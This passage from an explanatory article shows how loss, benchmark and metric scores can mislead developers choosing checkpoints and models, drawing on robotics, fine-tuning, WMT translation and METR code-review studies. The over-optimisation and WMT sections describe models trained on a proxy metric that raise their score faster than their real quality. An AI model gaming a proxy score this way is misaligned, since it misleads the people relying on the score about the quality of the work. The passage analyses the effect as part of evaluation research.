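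Movement error, which compares the model's output with what a person did, was also a poor guide. The Diffusion Policy models with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of their attempts the arm never left its resting position, and held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that failure because the person demonstrating always moved. The comparison across models is not entirely fair, since Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps and another model over 100. SmolVLA and a model called π0.5 can be compared more fairly because both were scored over 50 steps. With the most training data, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. The errors are too close for this to meet the test for a reversal, but a developer who relied on movement error would have had no reason to prefer π0.5, the much better model.

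Even runs with the same recipe can produce models with similar errors that behave differently. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four models started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their movement errors differed by about 1%.

### When the lowest loss is a good guide

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found the InstructGPT pattern in newer models. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. In every setting, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs, then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. But a judge model's scores for the customer's task held steady or improved through all eight epochs.

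A developer who chose eight epochs on that evidence could have made a serious mistake. Scores on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, got worse in about half the settings. In one, the score fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. Stopping at the lowest loss would have protected this ability, although neither the loss nor the customer's own test measured it. The judge model's verdict is also open to doubt, because the training examples had been refined until they passed the same judge, so its scores may favour models that imitate them closely. Each training length was also a separate run with its own schedule, so these were not successive checkpoints of a single run.

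O'Neill and colleagues also found that lower loss went with higher judged quality when the model, task and fine-tuning method were fixed. They compared 220 results from runs that varied the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) and the number of examples per step. The rank correlations between loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking by lowest loss and ranking by highest quality gave the same order. All of those runs lasted a single epoch, so they mostly ended before overconfidence could push the loss up.

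Loss can also be useful later in training if the product makes many attempts at each problem. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned models to write varied solutions to programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. On one benchmark, the validation loss was 0.409, 0.389, 0.444 and 0.501 after epochs 1, 2, 3 and 5. Epoch 2, which had the lowest loss, was also among the best epochs for number of problems solved. This fits the invented example above, in which an overconfident model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

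For agents, the loss curve may be a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), three models trained on different versions of the data all reached their lowest loss near step 600. One of them also had its best average accuracy on four agent benchmarks at that point, but the other two did best at step 1,396, the end of training. The study measured only four checkpoints per run, so accuracy could have peaked between them.

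Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study of 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss reduced accuracy by an average of 0.76 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32) compared with keeping the last checkpoint. This drop was small compared with the failures in robotics.

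Chang and colleagues also tried choosing checkpoints by the accuracy of their generated answers. In 60 mathematics runs with just over 300 validation examples, this beat the loss rule by 0.71 points, but it beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. They then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions, following a plan fixed in advance. The loss rule did 0.96 points worse than the last checkpoint, and choosing by accuracy did 0.09 points better, which was again within noise. A developer who replaces loss with a better measure should therefore check that it also beats using the last checkpoint.

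### Checkpoints that will go on to further training

Developers often have to choose a checkpoint as the starting point for the next stage of training. *The Magic Correlations* reports that pretraining results vary dramatically in how reliably they predict performance after fine-tuning. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) shows how they can mislead. It reports results from fine-tuning successive checkpoints of models pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, for practical tasks. Between epochs 29 and 49, one model's pretraining loss improved from 6.214 to 6.079, but its accuracy after fine-tuning dropped from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's accuracy also fell by about two points as its pretraining loss improved, with declines on 16 of 23 tasks. Chance alone would produce at least that many declines about 5% of the time, so the second case is suggestive rather than conclusive.

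High scores on the target task can mislead as well. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied checkpoints that had gone through between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of fine-tuning on code. Each then went through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of g answers to a problem and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. If the model solves a problem with probability p and each answer earns 1 or 0, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is

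p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

With eight answers, the expected variance within a group is 0.22 when the success rate p is 0.5, but under 0.01 when p is 0.01. If every answer in a group fails, the variance is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Long fine-tuning can cause this by making the model write nearly the same answer every time.

For one of the two models tested, the checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it. The share of problems solved within ten attempts ranged from 0.806 for the best starting checkpoint to 0.481 for the worst, averaged over three seeds. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck. This is one of the strongest cases of reversal for a developer choosing where to start reinforcement learning, although both scores came from automated tests. A developer who plans to release a checkpoint as it is may still be right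 to choose the one with the higher score.

Checkpoints with similar benchmark scores can also turn out very differently after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of one model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of one another on instruction-following, refusals and general ability. After further training, again identical for all six, they ended up very different. The early scores were too close for this to count as a reversal of the benchmark ranking, but a developer would have been wrong to treat the six as interchangeable.

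### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

A checkpoint can also come first because training stopped at a lucky moment. In *Signal and Noise*, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters spanned 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a test of school science. If that spread were all normally distributed noise, its standard deviation would be about 0.4 points, and the best of the 30 would score almost 0.9 points above a typical one.

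The researchers also trained 20 such models, ten differing only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. Benchmarks that varied more across these runs also varied more across the last checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore estimate how much luck affects a benchmark without training more models. The researchers recommend averaging scores over several late checkpoints, which made small models better predictors of large ones. Averaging helps a developer compare two training recipes, but not decide which late checkpoint to keep.

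*Signal and Noise* also found that perplexity often gives more consistent results than accuracy for such comparisons. This is compatible with the failures of validation loss described above, because a measure with little noise can still rank the wrong checkpoint first every time.

Some benchmark scores vary much more between checkpoints than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra early training stage in 12 settings, comparing its effect at one checkpoint with its average effect over the second half of training. On a group of practical tasks, the two estimates differed by 0.54 points on average and never had opposite signs. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, a single checkpoint was not enough to tell whether the extra stage had helped.

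Chang and colleagues measured how much of a winning checkpoint's lead is luck. They split each set of test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the questions used to pick it but by only 0.05 on the others, so almost all of its lead came from the winner's curse.

### What developers publish about their choice

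*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers do not report how the checkpoint was chosen. In its experiments, using the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training length raised scores by 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main conclusions did not change, but several differences of less than a point reversed direction.

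Teams that do explain their choice often use a judge model. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned a model for 15 epochs and tested it on 100 held-out prompts after each one. The team kept epoch 11, which had the highest judged win rate after a correction for answer length. It rejected validation loss as the criterion, citing InstructGPT and LIMA. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a neighbouring epoch could easily have won on a different set of prompts.

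In the report on the Tamil model *Agaram 2.5B*, the released checkpoint beat an earlier one on the automatic checks, with 16 exact tool calls against 14 and slightly better translation in both directions. On a final set of sealed prompts, which the team had cut from 200 to 100, it met the combined standard against only one of its two opponents. The report lists its release among five departures from the written plans. The human reading was mixed and raised doubts, but it did not clearly favour another checkpoint or reverse the choice suggested by the automatic scores.

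The checkpoint for Paritok-4B, the model that shortens material for coding agents, was chosen on hands-on testing despite the scores. But the four live tests are too few to establish that the two methods rank the checkpoints differently.

Few developers publish the checkpoints they rejected, and fewer still publish human ratings of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model's lowest-loss or highest-scoring checkpoint would have been better than the one released. Developers could find out for short answers with only about 32 hours of human rating. People would compare the released checkpoint with the lowest-loss one on 385 prompts, enough to confirm a 55% preference, at five minutes per comparison.

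## When a model has been trained on the score

Developers use scores to choose between finished models, and many also train models to raise those scores. This training makes the scores a worse guide to which model is best. In the extreme case, called over-optimisation, the developer optimises a proxy (a convenient measure used in place of the quality people care about) so heavily that real quality falls while the score keeps rising.

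### How over-optimisation works

Suppose a learned metric scores translations fairly well but overrates smooth sentences that leave out part of the original. The translation model rarely leaves anything out at first. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more common. Early in training, this mostly means better translations, because the model has many real mistakes to correct, so the score and the quality rise together. Once the easy mistakes are gone, omission is one of the few remaining ways to gain points, so the model omits more and more while its score keeps going up.

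An over-optimised model, unlike a checkpoint that scored well by luck, keeps its lead on new questions because the metric has the same flaw there. The developer needs a different measure or human reviewers to find the problem.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted curves to this pattern. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models, which served as the proxies. The researchers then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

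KL = average of log(p_new / p_start),

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and the starting model give to an answer, and the average runs over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. With d = √KL, the gain in real quality followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy, so researchers have to fit them to data each time.

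This invented example uses the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1 and, for simplicity, sets the proxy score equal to d.

| Distance d | Proxy score | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The slope of the quality curve is 1 − 0.2d, so quality peaks at d = 5 and loses all its gains by d = 10, while the proxy score keeps rising. If a developer has versions at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 and picks the one with the highest proxy score, it will release the version at 8. That version is no better than the one at 2, and its selection regret is 0.8.

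Best-of-n sampling moves a model slowly. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers. With these invented constants, a developer could not reach the peak in practice. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines more gently, so the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n.

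The proxy can rank two models in the wrong order well before quality starts to fall. Suppose a rival developer's model, never trained on this proxy, has a quality and a proxy score that are both 2.7. The model at d = 4 has a proxy score of 4 and a quality of 2.4. It ranks first on the proxy, but careful reviewers would rank it second, even though its quality is still improving. The reversal shows that training raised the score more than the quality, without showing that training made the model worse.

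The experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so the fitted curves are better evidence for the general shape than for the point at which a real product would start to get worse.

### How WMT ranks translation systems

The yearly WMT translation contest offers the fullest public record of models trained on scores. The organisers score the same translations automatically and with human annotators, so differences in settings or software cannot explain a disagreement between the two sets of scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which teams submitted 36 systems and the organisers added 24, mostly large language models. People evaluated about 18 of the 60 systems in each of 16 language pairs.

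For most language pairs, the automatic ranking combined five scores. Two came from the judge models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were given a prompt called GEMBA-ESA that names the target language. The other three came from the learned metrics MetricX and XCOMET, which compare a translation with a professional reference translation, and CometKiwi, which uses only the original text and the translation. Nobody has established that these metrics work for Bhojpuri or Maasai, so for those languages the organisers relied on chrF++, which counts the short sequences of characters and words that a translation shares with the reference.

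To combine the five, the organisers took each system's score x on a metric and computed

z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile),

where the median, the highest score and the percentile come from all the systems in that language pair. This keeps a few terrible entries from squeezing the good ones together. They then averaged z over the metrics and stretched the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. The resulting figure, AutoRank, is a distance as well as an order. In English to Russian, the second-placed system had an AutoRank of 4.2, so the winner was a long way ahead.

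For 14 of the 16 pairs, annotators used a protocol called Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator reads a passage of roughly 100 words within its document, marks each error as minor or major, then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Annotators mark the errors first so that they have them in mind when choosing a score. Each passage gets two annotations. For Korean and for Japanese to Chinese, professional translators used MQM, an older and more detailed scheme in which a formula converts the type and severity of each error into penalty points, so a perfect translation scores zero.

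Most ESA annotators were translators, linguists or bilingual workers with a good record on their platform, so this counts as careful evaluation, though some of the work was quick. The average time per passage ranged from 23 seconds (English to Ukrainian) to 101 seconds (English to Italian). The correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese.

### The automatic winners of 2024 and 2025

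*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, had the best automatic score in every language pair. In the human evaluation, it won 8 of the 11 pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, won 9. The totals overlap because systems that the annotators could not separate shared a win. The automatic ranking had found a very good system but wrongly made it look dominant.

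The gap between the automatic and human rankings was wider in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a model from the Chinese company Tencent with only 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the human ranking, placing in the top group in 14 pairs. The table shows how human annotators ranked each automatic winner. Ranks are given as ranges because neighbouring systems may not differ significantly, and they count the professional's reference translation as an entrant. Regret is how far the automatic winner's human score fell below that of the best machine translation system.

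| Language pair | Automatic winner's human rank | Its human score | Best system by human score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 73.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 14.4 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 8.5 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 5.9 |
| English to Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | 5.0 |
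| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | 3.5 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 3.2 |
| English to Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | 2.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | 1.9 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 1.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | 1.1 |
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GemTrans, 79.4 | 0.7 |
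| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | Algharb, 88.4 | 0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 1 | 94.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | 0 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | −6.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −4.4 | 1.7 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −2.5 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, −2.5 | 0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except Bhojpuri, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both rankings. Annotators placed at least one other system significantly higher in 13 of the 15 pairs where Shy-hunyuan-MT was the automatic winner. It shared first place in Italian and had the best score of any machine in Korean.

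Most of these 13 look like real rank reversals, but some are weaker. The organisers tested the differences in human scores for significance, but not the differences in automatic scores. In Czech to Ukrainian, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AutoRank of 1.1 against the winner's 1.0, so the automatic lead may be noise. In Chinese, the regret is only 0.2 points, too small for a customer to notice. Across the 13 pairs that Shy-hunyuan-MT led and that have ESA scores, the median regret is 3.2 points. A developer who trusted AutoRank would usually have ended up with a good translator, sometimes a mediocre one, and in one language a useless one.

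AutoRank also decided which systems people evaluated. The organisers reserved eight places for the best systems that met the contest's limits on size and openness, then added the best of the rest until they had about 18. In Egyptian Arabic, a small open system called IRB-MT qualified only through one of those reserved places. Its AutoRank of 11.1 was worse than those of several excluded systems, but annotators gave it 51.9 points and seventh place, far above the automatic winner. Some of the excluded systems may have been just as good, but the organisers kept those systems' automatic ranks as the official result.

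### How much of this comes from training on the metrics

The organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, say the discrepancy may have arisen because the team behind Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it on close relatives of the metrics in AutoRank. Its reward in reinforcement learning came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of AutoRank's learned metrics, and from the GEMBA instructions with DeepSeek V3 as the judge model. The explanation is more convincing because the organisers had warned of such an effect before the human results came out. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) cautioned that the automatic scores could favour systems that use metrics in training or to choose their outputs.

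The scores in the preliminary ranking also fit this explanation. In English to Czech, all three learned metrics placed Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the widest relative gap on XCOMET (0.639 to 0.574). GPT-4.1 as a judge gave Gemini 91.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 89.4, and Command A scored them almost equally. The human annotators also preferred Gemini. AutoRank gave the five scores equal weight, so the three learned metrics decided the order. Averaging several metrics protects against a fault in one of them, but these three are similar models trained on similar human ratings, and their errors overlap. MetricX favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT even though the organisers do not list it among the model's training rewards.

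Removing Shy-hunyuan-MT from the 15 rankings it led gives another rough check. In seven of them, the new automatic leader is the system that people scored highest among the remaining machines. In six of the other eight, the new leader is Wenyiil, CommandA-WMT or In2x. All three teams had used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system generates many translations, uses a metric to compare each with the others, and outputs the one with the highest average score. So even without its most extreme entry, AutoRank tended to overrate systems that had used metrics to choose their output.

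No one has published human scores for Shy-hunyuan-MT from before and after its reinforcement learning, so there is no direct evidence of how the training affected its quality. The training may well have helped. Human annotators scored the system highest of the small open entries in 10 language pairs, ahead of several about twice its size. It looks more like the model at d = 4 in the invented example, whose score rose faster than its quality, than like a model whose quality is past its peak.

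**The wrong variety of a language.** The contest asked for the Arabic that people speak in Egypt, but many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety common to the Arab world. Nine systems scored below 4 points out of 100, including CommandR7B and AyaExpanse-8B, two general chat models that the organisers had added to the contest, and an online translation service. Because these systems failed too, training on AutoRank's metrics cannot be the main cause of the collapse in Egyptian Arabic.

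CometKiwi missed the failure because it receives no label for the target language, so a fluent, accurate translation into the wrong variety can earn a high score. The judge models did receive the name of the language. The five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest were the same five machines that people put at the top, although one of them was GPT-4.1 itself. But GPT-4.1 penalized the wrong variety far less than the annotators, who had been asked to check for Egyptian Arabic. It gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 points, and they gave it 3.2.

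When asked to translate into Maasai, some systems wrote Swahili. This language pair provides little evidence about training on metrics, because the automatic ranking used only chrF++ and the human scores are hard to interpret. The professional translation got only 9.6 points, and the annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.17. For Serbian, the contest asked for Cyrillic script, but a system called UvA-MT wrote 96% of its words in the Latin alphabet. Annotators sometimes marked every word of such text as an error, yet their scores for it ranged from 10 to 90. Human annotators, too, may need an explicit rule for scoring output that is good but isn't what the user asked for.

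The two evaluations also used different material. For speech, annotators could watch the original video, while the metrics relied on an automatic transcript with mistakes. A system that used the recording to correct those mistakes could score lower on the metrics as a result.

### The 2026 contest

For 2026 the organisers stopped using metrics to choose which systems human annotators would evaluate. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, told participants in March that annotators would evaluate every system. The published rules (WMT, 2026) allowed obviously broken entries to be removed and promised that there would be no preliminary ranking from automatic scores. To make this affordable, the organisers planned to collect fewer judgments on weaker systems as results came in. They also planned to use a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators compare systems' translations, and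 added instructions about tone, terminology or format to the texts. Translations that ignored these instructions would lose points.

The resulting data contain 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors for 48 systems. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores for 16 language pairs with 44 systems. Translations that professionals had written from scratch came first. The strongest participating systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, UvA-MT and three called TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen. Machine translations corrected by people came eighth if every passage counted equally, and second if every document did. The ranks differ because a spoken document was always a single passage, while a software document could contain as many as 37. The same human judgments can therefore produce two defensible rankings, and the organisers' data do not indicate which way of averaging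 is official.

There was no automatic ranking in 2026, so there is no official automatic winner to compare with the human one. But a separate WMT task tested how well automated measures predicted the human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results for eight language pairs. The last column gives each measure's soft pairwise accuracy against the human scores.

| Automated measure | Type | Soft pairwise accuracy |
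|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Judge model | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge model | 0.920 |
| chrF | Character overlap with a reference | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | Learned metric with a reference | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | Learned metric with a reference | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Learned metric without a reference | 0.724 |

The best judge models ranked systems most accurately, but surprisingly, chrF, which only counts shared characters, ranked them better than the learned metrics did. Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained on one of those learned metrics, XCOMET XXL, a year earlier. One explanation is that many teams now train on learned metrics or use them to pick outputs, while few do either with chrF. The table can't confirm this, because the learned metrics may also have worked poorly on long passages and with the new instructions. COMET22 was slightly better than chrF at predicting which translation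 of a single passage people would score higher, so the ranking of whole systems suffered most.

Judge models could also become less reliable as more teams train on them, and they can favour their own output. *Hy-MT3* scores translations with TransRubric, the team's own method, which averages the scores of two judge models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also has the highest average TransRubric score in the report, 94.09, when it is allowed to reason before answering. With a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it came fourth, within 0.6 points of first place. Nobody can tell which judge was right without human scores for those translations, but a developer comparing models should use a judge that is not one of the candidates.

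### When metrics choose single translations

A metric that ranks whole systems fairly well can be nearly useless for choosing between good translations of one text. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the human scores from 2025 in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. For each of about 200 texts in two language pairs, they drew eight of the competing translations at random and checked whether an automated measure could pick the one with the highest human score. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The learned metrics succeeded 14 to 18% of the time for English to Chinese and 11 to 18% for English to Russian. The best judge models, which compared the translations two at a time, reached 22% for Chinese and 37% for Russian.

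The human scores are part of the problem. Annotators agreed with one another only weakly in both languages, so the translation with the highest score was often not clearly the best, and even a perfect measure would fairly often have picked a different one. But this cannot explain why the judge models did so much better than the metrics on the same scores. For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash choose among drafts from two strong models, and the entry finished among the six strongest participants. The quality of the drafts probably explains much of that result.

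Kanojia and colleagues relied on learned metrics for this job on a large scale. Ten language pairs in the 2026 contest had no human reference translations, so the researchers built substitutes, called pseudo-references, for those ten and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts, which gave 26 combinations of model and prompt and about 80,000 translations. Three metrics that need no reference (MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL) scored each translation. The first version of the selection program ranked each document's candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi, and kept the one with the best average rank.

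When the researchers ran a language identifier on the chosen translations, it flagged 154 of the 3,277 as in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts that the identifier had mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145 real errors. Most occurred when the target language had a much larger neighbour. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

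One of the documents is a transcript of film dialogue. The instructions named Kazakh as the target language twice, but one model wrote fluent Russian. MetricX, which estimates errors on a scale from 0 to 25 where lower is better, gave the Russian text 1.65 and the best Kazakh translation 2.58. The Russian text also had the best scores on the other two metrics, so reweighting the three would not have rejected it.

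The researchers added a penalty for text in the wrong language. The final program standardised each candidate's MetricX score against the others for the same document, with higher scores better, and then subtracted 3 × p if the identifier classified the language as wrong, where p is the identifier's confidence from 0 to 1. The Russian text fell from 0.82 to −2.18, so a Kazakh one with 0.71 was selected instead. According to the same identifier, the final selection had no documents in the wrong language. The penalty worked because the identifier measured something that the metrics did not, and it barely lowered the average MetricX score.

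It did not fix the choice between translations in the right language. The researchers had entered their final selection in the contest, so human annotators scored it along with the other systems. It came 13th of 44 with passages weighted equally, and 20th with documents weighted equally. Where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored within about two points of each of the six strongest systems. Where the program had kept one by a smaller open model, it scored 14 to 17 points behind them, and about 24 points behind on spoken documents.

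Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry averaged 82.8 points on the first group of passages and 82.5 on the second, so the two groups were about equally hard and difficulty does not explain the poor result. The program already had translations by Gemini and GPT-5.5 for the second group but chose worse ones. Kanojia and colleagues roughly estimate that always keeping one of those two translations would have raised the average from 75.9 to about 81.

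MetricX gave TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google, the best average of the seven models, ahead of both GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Annotators gave the TranslateGemma texts that the program selected an average of 54 points, and the selected Gemini texts an average of 81. These averages cover different documents, so they don't compare the two models cleanly. But the comparison on identical passages also favors Gemini, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same families of metrics. They do not show that this happened with the models that MetricX overrated, so it is also possible that the metric misses certain kinds of errors.

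Before settling on MetricX, the researchers took the sensible precaution of comparing the three metrics with human scores from the 2025 contest. MetricX agreed best with the human rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29, against 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. That was still weak agreement, and the 2026 candidates came from newer models. The metric that did best on last year's systems may not be reliable for models that developers have built or tuned since.

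The flawed pseudo-references were still useful for ranking systems. On 1,363 passages that a professional had also translated from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind of reference. Tau with the human ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the professional ones. Errors in single documents seem to matter less when a ranking averages over many documents, unless the errors favour a particular system. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the pseudo-references, and over all 16 language pairs it had the highest chrF score against them, while human annotators ranked it eighth.

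## When the benchmark leaves out what experts check

A benchmark can rank the wrong model first even when nobody has trained a model on it and its scores are accurate. Most benchmarks cover only part of a job, usually the part that a program can check. Experts who look at the whole job may prefer a lower-scoring model because it is better at the rest.

### How an omission reverses the order

Suppose a company is comparing two coding models, J and K. J's code passes the tests on 80% of tasks and K's on 74%. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, find the design and style of J's code acceptable 40% of the time and K's 55%. If the company gives the tests a weight of w, each model's overall score is

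w × (% passing tests) + (1 − w) × (% with acceptable code).

| Weight on tests | J's score | K's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.8 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| 0.2 | 48.0 | 58.8 |

J leads by 6 points on tests and K leads by 15 on code. If tests have weight w and code has weight 1 − w, the models tie when 6w = 15(1 − w), so J ranks first only when w is above about 0.71. A benchmark that only runs tests sets w to 1, though its builders may not have meant to ignore design.

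If J had also written the more acceptable code, K would not have ranked first under any weighting. Leaving a quality out of a benchmark therefore does less harm the more closely that quality rises and falls with the measured one.

A weighted average also lets working code make up for bad design, but a maintainer will not merge badly designed code just because it works. If the two qualities are independent, 32% of J's patches (proposed changes to the code) would both work and be acceptable, compared with 41% of K's. The company would then prefer K without choosing any weights.

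### Code that passes its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with reviewers' verdicts. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (95% interval ±19 points). The researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

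Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four included inadequate tests, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. Faults other than core-function errors were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones. Four patches is a very small sample, but if the pattern held more widely, a model's test score would be of little use in predicting the quality of its tests, documentation and formatting.

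The reviewers were METR's own staff and knew that an AI had written the patches. The study included only one model, so it can show a gap between benchmark scores and reviewers' judgments, but not whether the two would rank models differently.

METR (2026) improved on this design by recruiting four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, without being told who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

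Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) below the pass rates on the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), the maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that had passed, depending on the model.

The study helped the models by having maintainers ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches had in the earlier study. It also put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

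Simon Ritter, deputy chief technology officer at the software company Azul, objected in LeadDev that good and bad style depend on the maintainer's opinion. Comparing the models with the human patches partly addresses this, since strict maintainers would reject those too. The researchers also counted the patches that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores on this measure were again roughly half their test scores, so minor quibbles cannot account for most of the gap. But dividing by 68% corrects only for general strictness. If these four maintainers happened to dislike one model's style, that model would still rank too low.

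The order of the models may have changed too. METR also estimated each model's time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
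| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

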